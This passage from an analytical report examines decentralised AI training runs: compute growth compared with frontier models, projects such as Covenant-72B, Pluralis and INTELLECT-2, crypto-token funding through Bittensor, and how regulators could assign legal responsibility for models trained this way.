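No larger run over the ordinary internet was publicly known by early December 2026. Marin, a bigger project, is open in a different sense, because its developers publish their code, experiments and training logs as they work. Open Athena doesn't present it as training over the internet. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens. By the same formula, this takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B but a quarter of the EU threshold. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing.

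### Whether decentralised runs could catch up

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years (4^5 = 1,024), at the end of 2030. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which would fit a starting gap of about 2,000 times.

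To catch up in five years, decentralised runs would have to grow 20-fold each year, or 3.2 million-fold in total. Epoch AI doubts that enough chips could be found for this. The largest project of this kind so far is Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model from the GPT-4 generation. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips and buildings could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations.

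From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000. It thinks the rapid growth could last three to six years, but at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Frontier runs would by then be nearly 100 times larger than they are now, so decentralised runs would still be about 20 times smaller.

The slowdown may already have started. Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs of 2025 used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest known run completed in 2026, used about 25 times less. This is only one year of data, and a single well-funded project could return growth to its earlier rate.

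The inefficiency of distributed training may be a bigger obstacle than slow connections. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. Epoch AI was later more optimistic about the engineering, because developers have yet to combine many known ways to save bandwidth. But it still expects frontier companies to prefer large data centres, which are more efficient for anyone who can afford them.

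Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to spread over the internet. Machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only the text. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba. A project like this avoids the most expensive part of training only because a company with a large cluster has already done it and published the result.

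### Whether compliance costs drive these projects

Neither team lists regulation among its reasons. Lidin and colleagues want to make training cheaper and open it to people who can't finance a large cluster. Avraham and colleagues want to use graphics cards that otherwise wouldn't be used for training, and to let contributors share ownership of the result. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a paper on training with phones and other small devices, makes a similar case based on cost and energy use.

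People don't always state their motives, but the timing also suggests that licensing didn't prompt these projects. Decentralised training had been growing rapidly for years before the US government first tried to license model weights in January 2025. Pluralis had been training for four weeks when the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Its run had been full since May, so we can't tell from it whether the letter attracted more volunteers.

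Much of the money comes from people who hope a token will rise in value. Fortune (2024) reported that Polychain, Digital Currency Group and dao5 had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Bittensor's token, TAO. Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves told the magazine that the rise of centralised tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta had validated his project. According to Fortune (2025), Barry Silbert, who runs Digital Currency Group, has since started a company devoted to Bittensor and predicts that the combination of AI and crypto will be the industry's "next big wave". Grayscale's *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* argues that the need for decentralised AI will grow as the industry expands, but Grayscale has an interest in saying so because it runs a Bittensor trust.

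Investors like these might pay more for TAO if they expected governments to restrict ordinary AI companies. Regulation would then help fund decentralised training even if no developer moved to avoid it. This is plausible but would be hard to show, because TAO's price also depends on interest in AI and the state of the crypto market.

A company's country of registration could also be a sign of regulatory pressure if its founders chose that country for its lighter AI rules, but there is little public evidence that the founders of any of these projects did. Registering abroad would change little for a model this small.

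Above all, these projects have few compliance costs to avoid. Both 2026 runs were far below the thresholds for the main state and EU safety duties, so the same models would also have been exempt if trained on a conventional cluster. If Covenant AI offered its model in Europe, it might still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, because those EU duties start well below 10^25 FLOP and apply to decentralised training too.

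Lower thresholds could change the incentive. Peko Wan's upper estimate for a year of compliance work, $815,500, is about two and a half times the cost of renting the computing for Covenant-72B. A law that imposed compliance costs that high on every developer could stop such a project or give it a reason to try to avoid the law.

Prime Intellect's history suggests that convenience matters more. The company trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet in 2024, but used a centralised cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3. By October 2026 it was selling hosted AI services and had used more than 200 billion tokens from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to rewrite its coding agent (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026, *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*). A developer who doesn't want to depend on an American lab can use a capable Chinese open-weight model much more easily than they can train a weaker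 model with strangers.

### Who could be held responsible

Epoch AI warns that decentralised training could limit regulators whose rules rely on training taking place in large data centres. But regulators can also act against the people who organise a run, distribute the model or finance the network. It is largely untested who counts as the developer when strangers supply the machines.

The company that organises the training is the most likely to be held legally responsible as the model's developer. Pluralis wrote the software, chose the training text and decided which machines could join. Covenant AI designed its model, set the training schedule and published the weights. If either company trained a model above a legal threshold, it would struggle to argue that the model had no developer. Someone who lent Pluralis a graphics card for a week is less likely to be held responsible, because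 they held only part of the model and had no say in its design.

Hosting companies are involved during training as well as after release. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company. If a court had ordered Cloudflare to close those accounts, the run would have stopped, at least for a while. Pluralis saved copies of its model to commercial cloud storage. A company that later sells access to either model would have its own duties to customers and regulators.

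Whoever controls the token may also be responsible, but it can be hard to establish who that is. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, of keeping effective control of a network that was supposed to have no controller. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people jointly approve Bittensor's upgrades, an arrangement Dare called "decentralization theatre". Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15 per cent within two hours. Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's part of the network. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied he could do so.

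The dispute matters legally because a regulator needs someone who can carry out an order. That could be Steeves if Dare is right, but if Steeves is right, the regulator might have to deal with the three people who approve upgrades or with the companies that build on the network. Whatever kind of model the network trains, securities law could also apply to token sales, as it did to some of the 2017 coin offerings.

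Pluralis eventually wants to train models whose complete weights no participant ever holds or can extract, so that people can use a model only through the network that trained it. This would raise a harder problem. No single participant could hand over the model or withdraw it, but its weights wouldn't count as published, so the developers would lose the exemption from export rules for open-weight models. Pluralis-8B was not yet such a model, because the company ran machines in all seven stages and saved copies of their weights, so it could have assembled the whole model.
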